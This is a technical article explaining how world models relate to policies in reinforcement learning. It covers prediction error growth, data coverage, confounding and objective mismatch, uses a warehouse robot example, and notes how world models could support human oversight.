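# Separating a World Model from a Policy: Accuracy, Abstraction, Legibility and Uses in AI Safety

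## What a world model and a policy are, and three ways to separate them

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts what happens next, given the current situation and a chosen action. A policy is the rule or network that chooses the action. A chess player needs something like both, one to predict the board after rook takes pawn and the other to choose a move. The idea of an inner model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality (World Labs, *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, 2026). The technical form of the idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward which actions to take.

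Some AI systems keep the world model and the policy in separate pieces of software. In others, a single neural network does both jobs, and nobody can identify which weights make the predictions. The difference matters because a world model that engineers could build, extract or run separately from the policy would be useful in its own right, provided it stayed accurate and people could read it. Whether engineers can get such a model depends heavily on what "separately" means.

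### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. On the short route, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 and bumps a worker with probability 0.2. On the long route, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.8 and never bumps anyone. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and no penalty for bumping a worker.

The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot and the worker are and whether the parcel is still on board. The action, a, is what the robot does, here its choice of route. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′. If a whole trip counts as one step, the four probabilities above summarise this function. They are facts about the warehouse, so they stay the same whoever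 picks the route. A world model is an estimate of the transition function, written P̂(s′ | s, a).

Cameras and sensors rarely show the whole state, so in practice a system works from its history of observations and actions. A neural network often compresses this history into a vector called the latent state. The definitions stay more or less the same when the history replaces s. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) develops the whole subject in this more general setting.

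The reward, r(s, a), is the number that scores each step. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Put these together and the value function follows, which is the total discounted reward to expect from a state under a given policy:

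V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, π]

Suppose the robot returns to its depot after every trip and sets out again, and that γ = 0.5. Always taking the short route is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8. Always taking the long route is worth 1.6. So the policy with the highest value takes the short route and bumps a worker on one trip in five.

Nobody has to sum the series. A Bellman update takes any guess v at the value function and improves it by one step, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

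(Bv)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Starting from v = 0, the short-route policy gives 0.9, then 1.35, then 1.575, converging to 1.8. The policy enters the formula only through π and the world only through P, so it should be possible to change either one, or the reward, and keep the rest. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents this as the main attraction of world models, because a system that has learned how its environment responds can take on a new goal without learning that again. If the warehouse subtracts 5 from the reward for every bump, the short route is worth 0.9 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.1 per trip, while the long route is still worth 0.8. The robot can switch to the long route without making any new trips, as long as its model already tracked bumps.

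A rollout is a predicted sequence of future states. It helps to reserve the word "trajectory" for sequences that really happened, as Oh does. To produce a rollout from s₀, we draw an action a₀ from π(· | s₀), draw the next state s₁ from P̂(· | s₀, a₀), and repeat from s₁. A rollout needs actions, which either a policy chooses at each step or a person fixes in advance.

### Which "world model"

Current usage is much looser than this. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of object now called world models: models of how an environment responds to actions, models that predict in a latent space so that a policy can practise there, video predictors, interactive neural simulators, networks that predict abstract features instead of pixels, and generators of synthetic training data. World Labs, a company that builds such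 systems, sorts the field by output: renderers produce pixels, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. Under this scheme a policy is a kind of world model, so it is hard even to ask how to separate the two. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that the scheme classifies outputs without defining the internal model. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing power, but this definition is hardly more precise.

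From here on, "world model" means a model that takes an action as input and predicts what would happen if the agent performed it, which Yu and colleagues call the narrow reading. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends a similar distinction between models that forecast future states under given actions and generators of realistic footage that may offer no control. A world model's output can be video, text, a vector or a table of probabilities, as long as its input includes the action.

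Suppose the robot took the short route on 70% of its past trips, and someone fits a predictor to the records without including the route as an input. It will learn a 0.14 chance of a bump and a 0.87 chance of a delivery, which are correct averages over the past trips but wrong for either route. Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of prediction with notation from causal inference. P(future | history) describes what tends to follow under the behaviour policy, the policy whose actions produced the data. P(future | history, do(actions)) describes what follows when somebody sets the actions from outside, so only this version predicts what would happen if the warehouse changed the route.

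### Three senses of "separate"

A world model can be separate from a policy in its parts, in its training or in its use.

- Separate parts: the world model has its own weights, which the policy does not share.
- Separate training: the loss, the error score that training drives down, does not mention the policy.
- Separate use: the world model stays accurate for policies other than the behaviour policy.

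It is easy to confuse the first kind of separation in this list with the last. An engineer can sometimes remove a module that has its own name and its own loss and use it elsewhere, but not always.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one of the clearest examples of a world model and a policy that are separate parts and are trained separately. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and another to predict the next such code from the current one and the action. Neither network received the reward. They then trained the policy, a linear controller with 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the world model. The controller averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game. This score is weak evidence of separate use, because the controller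 drove in the real game with the world model's internal codes as inputs, and nobody relied on the model to forecast the results of unfamiliar driving. Their work on VizDoom, a game in which the player dodges fireballs, came closer to separate use, because they trained a policy entirely inside the learned model and then transferred it to the real game.

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at superhuman level, has separate components but trains them together. Its dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and the reward. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that all the components train at once on a single loss, which adds up the errors in predicted reward, value and policy. The paper also measures how well the model could serve other policies. In three simpler environments, the researchers took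 states that MuZero visited, listed every possible short sequence of actions, ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero's behaviour policy was to choose them, and compared predicted with actual reward. The error was larger for sequences that the policy was less likely to choose.

One might blame the joint loss for that, but separate training does not guarantee separate use either. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give the reason in a line of algebra. Suppose all the data come from an expert who always takes the action π_E(s) in state s, and let T(s, a) be the true next state. Then the predictor

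T̂(s, a) = T(s, π_E(s))

has zero error on the data and pays no attention to the action it receives. The loss never mentions the policy. The policy got in through the data.

Experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that real models do this to some extent. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. The positions and movements needed for Avoid-T all occur in the Push-T data, but in other combinations, because the Push-T expert heads for the block whenever it is far away. Nam and colleagues trained models on Push-T data alone, then used a search procedure that chose actions by trying out candidate sequences in each model. Success fell from 84.7% on Push-T to 27.3% on Avoid-T with LeWorldModel, and from 74.0% to 11.3% with DINO-WM. A Sensorimotor World Model scored 84.7% and 85.3%. Its training includes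 an extra task, inferring which action came between two successive latent states, which trains the latent state to retain information about whatever the actions affect. This does not solve the problem in general, since the same model's success dropped to 32.0% when the goal was to push the block into a different final pose.

The cause of the Avoid-T collapse is not entirely clear. When the team replaced the camera image with the objects' true positions, similar predictors succeeded at least 99% of the time on Avoid-T, so the collapse probably stems in good part from how the models encode unfamiliar images, and less from wrong predictions about movement. True positions were not enough when the new task was to push the block to that different pose, and success fell from around 90% to between 54% and 71%.

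Separate use without separate parts is also possible, at least on paper. Zhu points out that the joint probability of an action and its outcome splits into a policy and a world model:

P(a, s′ | s) = π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

A single network that learns to continue records of the form "state, action, state, action" learns both a world model and a policy, using the same weights and loss. If the records come from a robot that chose its route by tossing a coin, the network has plenty of data on both routes and can predict what happens on either one, whichever policy later chooses the route. But its predictions about the long route are guesswork if the robot always took the short one. Language models are networks of this general kind, and Zhu cautions that ordinary training on text does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions.

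One ability can also change without the other inside a single system. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) shifted the training mix heavily towards examples that supplied the true actions instead of noise. The policy got worse, while world prediction stayed fairly stable.

Reading the code shows whether a world model and a policy are separate parts and whether they are trained separately. How well the model works with a different policy is a matter of degree and must be measured. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's error as the policy diverged from the original. The error grew, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

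### Two tests: usefulness and legibility

A world model is useful if decisions or evaluations made with it hold up in the real environment, so the same model can be useful for one decision and not for another. Suppose a warehouse model puts the chance of delivery at 0.95 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one. Both figures are wrong, but the short route does have the higher chance. A robot that considers only deliveries when it picks a route loses nothing by relying on the model. A manager who used it to forecast deliveries by the long route would get a very inaccurate forecast. Yu and colleagues make this point about the whole field. They list policy evaluation, planning and policy optimisation, among others, as distinct uses that need different evidence, and they find papers that claim one use but give evidence suited to another.

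Low prediction error cannot replace the test. AnyGoal includes a two-room navigation task and a variant in which the agent must follow a new route through the same space. DriftWorld, a model that predicts in pixels, had about a hundredth of the error on the variant that it had on the original task, but success at planning with it fell from 90% to 73%.

A world model is legible if a person can read its predictions correctly and use them to answer questions. Reading a prediction correctly means understanding what the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is accurate. If the model gives a 0.2 chance of a bump on the short route, and the warehouse manager reads the prediction and answers 0.2 when asked how likely a bump is, the prediction is legible even if the true probability is different. A sentence or a small table would probably be legible, but a latent state holding the same information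 in a few hundred numbers would not be, unless someone had a way to decode it.

So a model can pass either test and fail the other. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gives the example of a renderer that makes a handsome picture of a planned hospital wing without showing whether the building would stand up. The picture is easy to read, but nobody should build from it. Realism is also different from legibility. A lifelike clip of the robot passing the worker is easy to watch, but it is only one draw from the model's predictions, and a viewer who sees nothing else will not learn that one draw in five ends in a collision.

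### Why safety comes into it

The robot's policy takes the short route because 0.9 is more than 0.8 and the reward ignores bumps. A supervisor can't learn about the danger to the worker by watching the policy choose, but could by querying a separate world model about both routes before the robot leaves. The model gives 0.2 for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the supervisor can send the robot the long way without having to trust how the policy chooses. This is the basic case for using world models in oversight, but it requires much more than separating the model from the policy. The model has to be right about the long route even if the robot has never taken it. It also has to represent bumps, which a value-equivalent model may leave out because it needs to be right only about what affects reward. The supervisor also has to be able to read the answer.

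The other motive is to learn about harm without causing it. To measure a bump rate of 0.2 on the real floor, the warehouse has to let the robot hit people about 20 times in 100 trips. Zhu notes that exploratory actions by physical machines can damage objects or violate safety constraints, and World Labs lists running scenarios too dangerous for reality as one use of simulators. The 20 collisions hurt nobody if they happen inside a world model, and neither do collisions in the thousands of simulated trips that might be used to train a new policy.

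Training a policy inside a model is risky because it pushes the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including its errors. Levine and colleagues call this model exploitation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and warn that the resulting policy can do substantially worse in reality than the model predicted. If the warehouse model wrongly showed that a route through the loading bay always leads to a delivery, a policy trained in it would learn to take that route, and the mistake would be discovered when the policy was used in the real loading bay, where forklifts operate.

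## One-step models and how their errors grow

A one-step model predicts only the next state. Engineers train it on records of the form (s, a, s′), each of which gives a state, an action and the state that followed. They adjust the model's parameters θ to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which is maximum-likelihood training:

maximise over θ: Σᵢ log P̂_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

With only a few states, this means counting. If the robot took the short route on 1,000 trips and bumped a worker on 200 of them, the bump probability that makes those records most likely is 0.2. A neural network does much the same but also generalises between similar states.

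Neither the policy π nor the reward r appears in the formula, so engineers can pool records from several policies. If we consider only the training loss, the one-step model is the easiest kind of world model to separate from a policy.

### From one step to many

To look h steps ahead, we apply the model h times. Writing f for a model that outputs a single next state:

ŝ_{t+h} = f(… f(f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}) …, a_{t+h−1})

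From the second step on, the model's input is its own previous prediction. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, point out that the model's own error then interacts with the small error in its input. The input may even be a state that cannot occur, such as a robot halfway inside a shelf. No training record starts from such a state, so the next prediction could be almost anything. The resulting growth in prediction error is called compounding error.

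A one-step model's errors can grow large within a few steps. In *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Asadi, Misra and colleagues trained such a model on 100 episodes of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. Its predicted frames were good for about three steps and then quickly became inaccurate. Ten steps ahead, the model failed to place the ball correctly in every test example.

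Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99. If errors are independent and a rollout never recovers from one, the chance that the rollout is still correct after 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

### What a small error can do to a value estimate

A wrong rollout matters only if it leads to a wrong judgement about a policy. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how wrong that judgement can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the total-variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most e. This distance is the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

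Let V be the value of some policy in the real environment, V̂ its value in the model, and D the largest gap between the two at any state. Write PV for the average value of the next state under the true probabilities, and P̂V for the same average under the model's. Since the rewards cancel, the Bellman equations give

V − V̂ = γ(PV − P̂V̂) = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

The first term is the damage from a single wrong prediction. The model puts at most e of the probability in the wrong place, and no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ), so this term is at most γe/(1−γ). The second term averages gaps that are never larger than D, so it is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γe/(1−γ) + γD, which rearranges to

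D ≤ γe/(1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because the model can make an error at every step and each error can affect all later rewards. Asadi, Kim and colleagues find the same pattern without discounting. Over H steps, their bound for a one-step model grows as H(H−1)/2, which is 45 for ten steps and 1,225 for fifty.

With γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. An error of e = 0.001 per step then allows a value error of up to 9.9. An error of e = 0.01 allows up to 99, which is almost no constraint, since no estimate on this scale can be wrong by more than 100.

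The bound is partly to blame for that. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, the derivation charges for a fresh e of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They track instead how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1−e)ᵗ, the same expression as in the 60% estimate. With exact rewards, their bound is

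D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e))

For γ = 0.99, this bound is about 9.0 when e = 0.001 and 49.7 when e = 0.01. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions. For example, a warehouse robot that earns 1 on every trip and never breaks down has a true value of 100. Under a model that wrongly gives it a 1% chance of breaking down for good on each trip, its value is about 50.3.

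When a manager uses the model to choose a policy, the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice this error. The model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it ranks first, and the two errors add up.

### When errors grow more slowly

These are worst cases, and errors are smaller in many environments. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of 1 cm to the robot's position, and the robot's movement at each step multiplies any existing error by ρ. If ρ = 0.5, perhaps because guide rails steer the robot back to the middle of the aisle, the error levels off at 2 cm. After 50 steps, the error is 50 cm if ρ = 1 and more than 11 metres if ρ = 1.1.

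Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, ran a test of this kind on simulated systems in which they could set ρ. When ρ was well below 1, the error of their neural networks soon settled at a steady level. The error rose quickly as ρ approached 1, and beyond 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. In these systems and several simulated robot tasks, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the model type or training details did. So we can infer little about long rollouts from one-step accuracy unless we also know what kind of system the model describes.

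A false belief about a discrete fact behaves differently, because nothing pushes it back toward the truth. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, using language models that predict how a simulated company will develop. They added a false fact to the model's description of the company, that it was losing $5,000 a week, and ran the model forward one step at a time. The model's score out of 100 fell by 8 points one step ahead and by 12 points ten steps ahead, so the mistake persisted for the whole rollout but did not grow rapidly. An irrelevant false fact made almost no difference.

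A system can also stop errors from building up by observing the world again. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists this among the main remedies, along with using several models to estimate uncertainty and keeping rollouts short. But a planner that looks only a few steps ahead gains little from having a model. Asadi, Misra and colleagues found that intermediate rollout lengths worked best in their control tasks.

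### Long rollouts in current models

Recent measurements show large differences between kinds of model, with text models doing best, at least in simulated environments with clear rules. Wang, Gao and colleagues had a recursive one-step model predict the same observations from further and further back. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, its score for factual accuracy fell from 94.5 at one step to 73.7 at ten. On the company simulation, it fell from 92.5 to 70.3. If each error had been independent and permanent, the scores would have fallen to roughly 57 and 46. This suggests that many errors do not spread, although the comparison is loose because the scores give credit for partly correct states.

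*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports an even slower decline. Diffusion models passed 96.8% of state checks in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25. Ordinary language models, which write one word at a time, fell from 96.1% to 89.4%.

Whether such drift matters depends on what an agent does with the predictions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents carry out tasks inside a text world model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. For household tasks in ALFWorld, a fine-tuned model predicted 99.9% of single steps exactly and the ratio was 0.96. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 79% and 0.67. A shop's search results are hard to predict word for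 word, though many wrong words are harmless.

Video models drift more visibly. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on more than 1,600 rollouts of up to 180 seconds. The models generate video in chunks of 12 to 40 frames and build each chunk on earlier ones, so a "step" here is a chunk. An AI agent steered the camera. Image-quality models scored the picture, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, scored everything else. Content scores, which covered geometry, objects and richness of detail, fell by 0.9 to 5.6 points per minute on a ten-point scale. Newer models often declined more slowly, but the fastest and slowest declines both came from models released in 2026.

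Picture quality degraded less than content, so a clip can still look sharp after its objects have stopped making sense. Most models had weak memory. When the camera left a room and came back from a new direction, the video often showed a completely different scene. All these scores measure whether the video is plausible and consistent. They don't measure whether it matches a real place, and a consistent video could still show the wrong outcome of an action.

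*Nano World Models* (2026) compares a model's predictions with real footage from a shooting game. In each 50-frame clip, the model saw four real frames and generated the other 46 one at a time. Error rose gradually. The predictions kept the layout of the scene, but details such as the look of the weapon drifted.

For models that predict in a latent space, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) includes a small visual comparison on robot tasks. The researchers replayed recorded sequences of 100 actions through three models. All three produced similar images at first, but by step 100 one model's predictions were badly corrupted in all three tasks from one benchmark. The model that held up best did the same job but was trained differently.

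Training schemes can reduce error growth by addressing its cause. A model ordinarily trains only on true histories but must predict from generated ones during a rollout, a mismatch known as exposure bias. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes several ways to reduce this mismatch for video, including adding noise to the training frames and running the model on its own samples during training. Another option is to predict the state several steps ahead directly, so that the model never has to use its own output as input.

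### Coverage: the behaviour policy decides where the model is accurate

If the model's error is at most e for every state and action, the bounds above hold for every policy, which would support separating the model from the policy. But maximum-likelihood training doesn't ensure that the error is this small everywhere. Its objective sums one term per record, so it weights situations by how often the behaviour policy reached them and gives no weight to those it never reached.

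No method, including maximum likelihood, can learn from the records what they do not contain. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves this with a choice between two actions. The behaviour policy always takes the first, which gives a reward of ½. The second gives 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another. Both environments produce identical records, so any learner must choose the second action with the same probability p in both. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by ½(1−p) in the first environment and ½p in the second, and one of these is always at least ¼. A single trial of the second action would show which environment the learner is in.

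In practice, a neural network will still output a prediction for the untried action, and there may be no sign in the prediction that it is a guess. Model exploitation adds to the danger.

Poor coverage doesn't explain every failure, however. Li and colleagues trained their models on the behaviour of one agent, GPT-4o, and the replay ratio in WebShop then ranged from 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet the ratio for GPT-4o itself was only 0.56, even though the training data covered its behaviour well. Unfamiliar behaviour cannot be the main explanation for that result, and Li and colleagues point instead to the shop's varied search results.

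### Confounding: what usually follows an action

Full coverage would still not be enough. Suppose a dispatcher chooses the robot's route after glancing down the short aisle, and the records contain the route and the outcome but not what the dispatcher saw. The aisle is busy half the time. On the short route, the robot bumps someone with probability 0.4 when the aisle is busy and never when it is clear, so the overall risk is 0.2, as before. The dispatcher chooses the short route 90% of the time when the aisle is clear and 10% of the time when it is busy. Over 1,000 trips, the expected numbers are:

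| Aisle | All trips | Trips by the short route | Bumps on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Busy | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 20 |

A one-step model trained on these records estimates a 20/500 = 0.04 chance of a bump on the short route. If the warehouse relies on this figure and always sends the robot by the short route, the robot will bump someone on 200 trips in 1,000, five times as often as the model predicts.

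The model takes the route as an input, the records include plenty of trips by both routes, and more data would only confirm the 0.04. That figure is a correct observational prediction of what follows when this dispatcher chooses the short route. The warehouse needed an interventional prediction, the do(actions) kind. If the dispatcher had chosen routes by coin toss, the same training would have produced 0.2, so the model's prediction partly reflects the dispatcher's policy. A camera that recorded whether the aisle was busy would solve the problem, because the model could then learn the two risks, 0 and 0.4, separately.

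Yu and colleagues show that the two kinds of prediction agree if the records give the true action, every action that matters has some chance of occurring in each situation, and no unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. They think that simulators and many well-instrumented tabletop robots meet these conditions. They are much more doubtful about models trained on videos of people, where no one recorded the actions and other software has to infer them.

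An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem. If the warehouse sets aside some of the dispatcher's trips for testing, the bump rate on the short route will again be about 0.04, and the model will pass. To reveal the problem, the tester has to choose the actions. Wang, Gao and colleagues did this with the simulated company by continuing one shared history under three strategies, such as rapid growth and cost cutting. They checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own strategy than to the outcomes of the other two. The one-step model had scored 92.5 on ordinary predictions one step ahead, but on this test it did worse than a forecaster that received no information about the strategies.

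### Objective mismatch: better predictions, worse decisions

Even with good data, the training loss may reward the wrong kind of accuracy. Maximum likelihood penalises an error about the colour of a parcel as much as an error about a forklift if both change the probability of the record by the same amount. For planning, an error matters only if it changes the choice of action. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and measured it in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run.

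They collected 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's likelihood score with the reward that a planner earned by using it. They computed the likelihood on three sets of data: expert runs, runs from the learning process itself, and samples from across the whole state space. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that had higher likelihood on expert runs, but the researchers found no clear relation for likelihood on samples from the whole state space. In the pole task, the reward also peaked and then fell during training while the likelihood on held-out data was still slowly improving.

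In one experiment, they attacked a model by changing only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model with a high likelihood can still lead to a low reward. It doesn't show how common such models are, because nobody would expect ordinary training to search for them.

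The study also tested a remedy that gave more weight in training to records close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. It also makes the model less separate from the policy, since the loss now depends on where a particular policy goes. By 2023, the literature on remedies was large enough for *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) to sort it into several families.

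Yu and colleagues argue that the same mismatch has reappeared in video world models, which researchers often judge by image quality. *Nano World Models* reports an example from the block-pushing task Push-T. Two models that predicted in latent spaces designed to capture meaning learned to nearly ignore the action, and planning with them failed completely. Planning with a third model, which used a latent space designed for reconstructing images, had some success. According to the paper, the training loss did too little to make the first two use the action.

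Text models also have a version of this problem, because most developers train them to produce text similar to the real environment's response. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a prediction instead by whether an agent that reads it would make the same decision in the real environment. Models trained on this criterion supported better planning in WebShop than models trained on textual similarity. The criterion is closer to what a planner needs, but it is undefined until someone specifies the agent, so the loss now depends on the policy.

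## Multi-step models and the policy hidden inside them

Predicting ten steps ahead directly removes one cause of compounding error, but where the robot will be in ten steps depends on the actions it takes in between. A multi-step model must either take those actions as input or assume something about how the robot will choose them. Another option is to keep the one-step model and train it differently.

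| Design | Input | Output | Assumption about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-sequence model | Current state and h actions | State h steps later | The agent fixes its actions in advance |
| One-step model trained on its own rollouts | Current state and one action | Next state | None when in use, but the training sequences come from the behaviour policy |
| Jump model | Current state, first action and sometimes a description of a policy | State at some later time | The agent follows a particular policy after the first action |

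### Models that take a sequence of actions

In their 2019 paper, Asadi, Kim and colleagues trained a separate function for each distance:

ŝ_{t+h} = T̂_h(s_t, a_t, …, a_{t+h−1}), for h = 1, …, H

A policy needs a state as input before it can choose an action, so a new kind of rollout supplies it with predicted states. The policy chooses its second action based on the state that T̂₁ predicts. T̂₂ then predicts the state after two steps from the original state and both actions. The intermediate predictions influence the choice of actions, but the model never takes them as input.

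Their theory compares upper bounds on the error in a policy's value over H steps. The one-step bound multiplies an error at step h by H − h, but with the action-sequence model, the error of each T̂_h counts once. The totals are:

- One-step model: H(H−1)/2 · C₁ + H(H−1)/2 · C₂
- Action-sequence model: (H−1) · C₁ + H(H−1)/2 · C₂

C₁ covers errors that do not depend on the length of the action sequence, such as the training error, and C₂ covers the extra difficulty of learning from longer sequences. For H = 8, the bounds are 28C₁ + 28C₂ and 7C₁ + 28C₂. The second bound is close to a quarter of the first if C₁ is much larger than C₂, but if the two are equal, the bound only falls from 56C₁ to 35C₁. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the policy acts the same way in the predicted states as in the real ones.

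The experiments used three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft. An agent learned its value function partly from simulated rollouts of up to eight steps. Averaged over 100 runs, the action-sequence model matched or beat the one-step model in all three tasks. It took about eight times as much computation to train, although the total running time less than doubled. In the 2018 version, Asadi, Misra and colleagues had found the one-step model more accurate in Acrobot when predicting only a few steps ahead. In Breakout, the multi-step model placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball, while the one-step model always lost the ball by step ten.

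Newer versions need only one network. The model in *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) takes action sequences of varying length and predicts the result in a single pass.

### A coin that the agent must match

With five possible actions, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of ten actions. A planner can try a sample of them, but a sample of the same size covers a smaller share as the sequences get longer.

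A bigger problem is that a fixed sequence can't react to events. Suppose an agent can look at a hidden coin before saying "heads" or "tails", and wins 1 if it names the side that is showing. The sequence "look, say heads" wins half the time, and so does "look, say tails". An agent that looks and then names what it sees wins every time, but no fixed sequence describes this behavior. If looking reduces the payoff by 0.1, a planner that compares fixed sequences will value looking first at 0.4 and guessing blind at 0.5, so it will guess blind, although looking and naming the side it sees is worth 0.9.

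The rollout procedure of Asadi, Kim and colleagues does not solve this. T̂₁ might predict that the coin shows heads, and the policy would then say "heads". But T̂₂ starts from the original state, where the coin is still hidden, so it predicts a win only half the time. Asadi, Kim and colleagues saw a related problem in a maze game with a randomly moving ghost. Their deterministic model predicted that the ghost would stay still, because that was the average of its moves. Planning improved when they let the model predict several outcomes, each with a probability.

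The behaviour policy can also get into an action-sequence model through the data. Suppose the records come from a player who looks and then names the correct side 90% of the time. Over 1,000 games, we expect 500 heads and 500 tails. The player says "heads" in 450 of the heads games and 50 of the tails games. The sequence "look, say heads" therefore appears 500 times and wins 450 times, so the model gives it a 0.9 chance of winning. But a player who decides in advance to say "heads" will win only half the time.

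This is the same confounding as in the dispatcher example, except that these records are complete. A one-step model trained on them gets the right answer because it takes the revealed coin as input and learns that saying "heads" wins exactly when the coin shows heads. So an action-sequence model avoids absorbing the policy only if the environment is deterministic or the actions in the data did not depend on chance events earlier in the sequence.

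One compromise is to commit to a short chunk of actions, predict the state at the end, and then choose the next chunk. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explores this approach for long tasks. Covering 100 steps in chunks of five takes 20 predictions instead of 100, and the agent can react every five steps, but only between chunks.

### One-step models trained on their own rollouts

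Engineers can also keep the one-step model and train it on the kind of input it will meet in a rollout. Starting from a recorded state s_t, they apply the model k times with the recorded actions to get ŝ_{t+k}, and compare each prediction with what really happened:

minimise over θ: Σ_t Σ_{k=1}^{H} ‖s_{t+k} − ŝ_{t+k}‖²

This trains the model to recover from its own mistakes. MuZero's joint loss also covers several steps, but it does not score predicted states. Because the model still takes one action at a time, a policy can react during a rollout. In the coin game, the policy would observe the predicted coin and name it.

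The training depends more on the policy than ordinary one-step training does, because the loss depends on whole sequences of actions that the behaviour policy chose. The 2018 paper by Asadi, Misra and colleagues cites a theoretical result by Erik Talvitie that this kind of training can fail badly when the policy is random. The coin game suggests a reason, because the loss penalises even a model with the correct odds when its rollout draws heads and the recorded coin was tails.

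Early in training, a long rollout consists mostly of errors and takes a lot of computation. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) proposes stopping each rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high, so that rollouts get longer as the model improves.

### Models that jump ahead under a policy

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often an agent will visit each state if it follows a given policy, with later visits counting for less. In *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020), Janner, Mordatch and Levine turned this idea into a neural network that generates future states, which they called a γ-model. Imagine that the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The γ-model predicts the state in which it stops:

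μ(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^{k−1} P(s_{t+k} = s⁺ | s_t = s, a_t = a, π)

For γ = 0.99, the average jump is 100 steps long.

Training a γ-model requires only records of single steps. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the recorded next state. Otherwise, it is a sample from the model itself, starting from that next state and the action that π would choose there. Records from one policy can therefore be used to train a γ-model of another, as long as they cover the states and actions that arise under the other policy.

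The reward plays no part in this. We value a policy by averaging the reward over the sampled states and dividing by 1 − γ. In the warehouse, where one trip is one step and γ = 0.5, a sampled future trip by the short route ends in a delivery with probability 0.9, so the value is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the same as before. If the warehouse then subtracts 5 for each bump, we can compute the new value, −0.1/0.5 = −0.2, without retraining the model. But we can't use the model to value always taking the long route, because every sample assumes that the robot keeps taking the short one.

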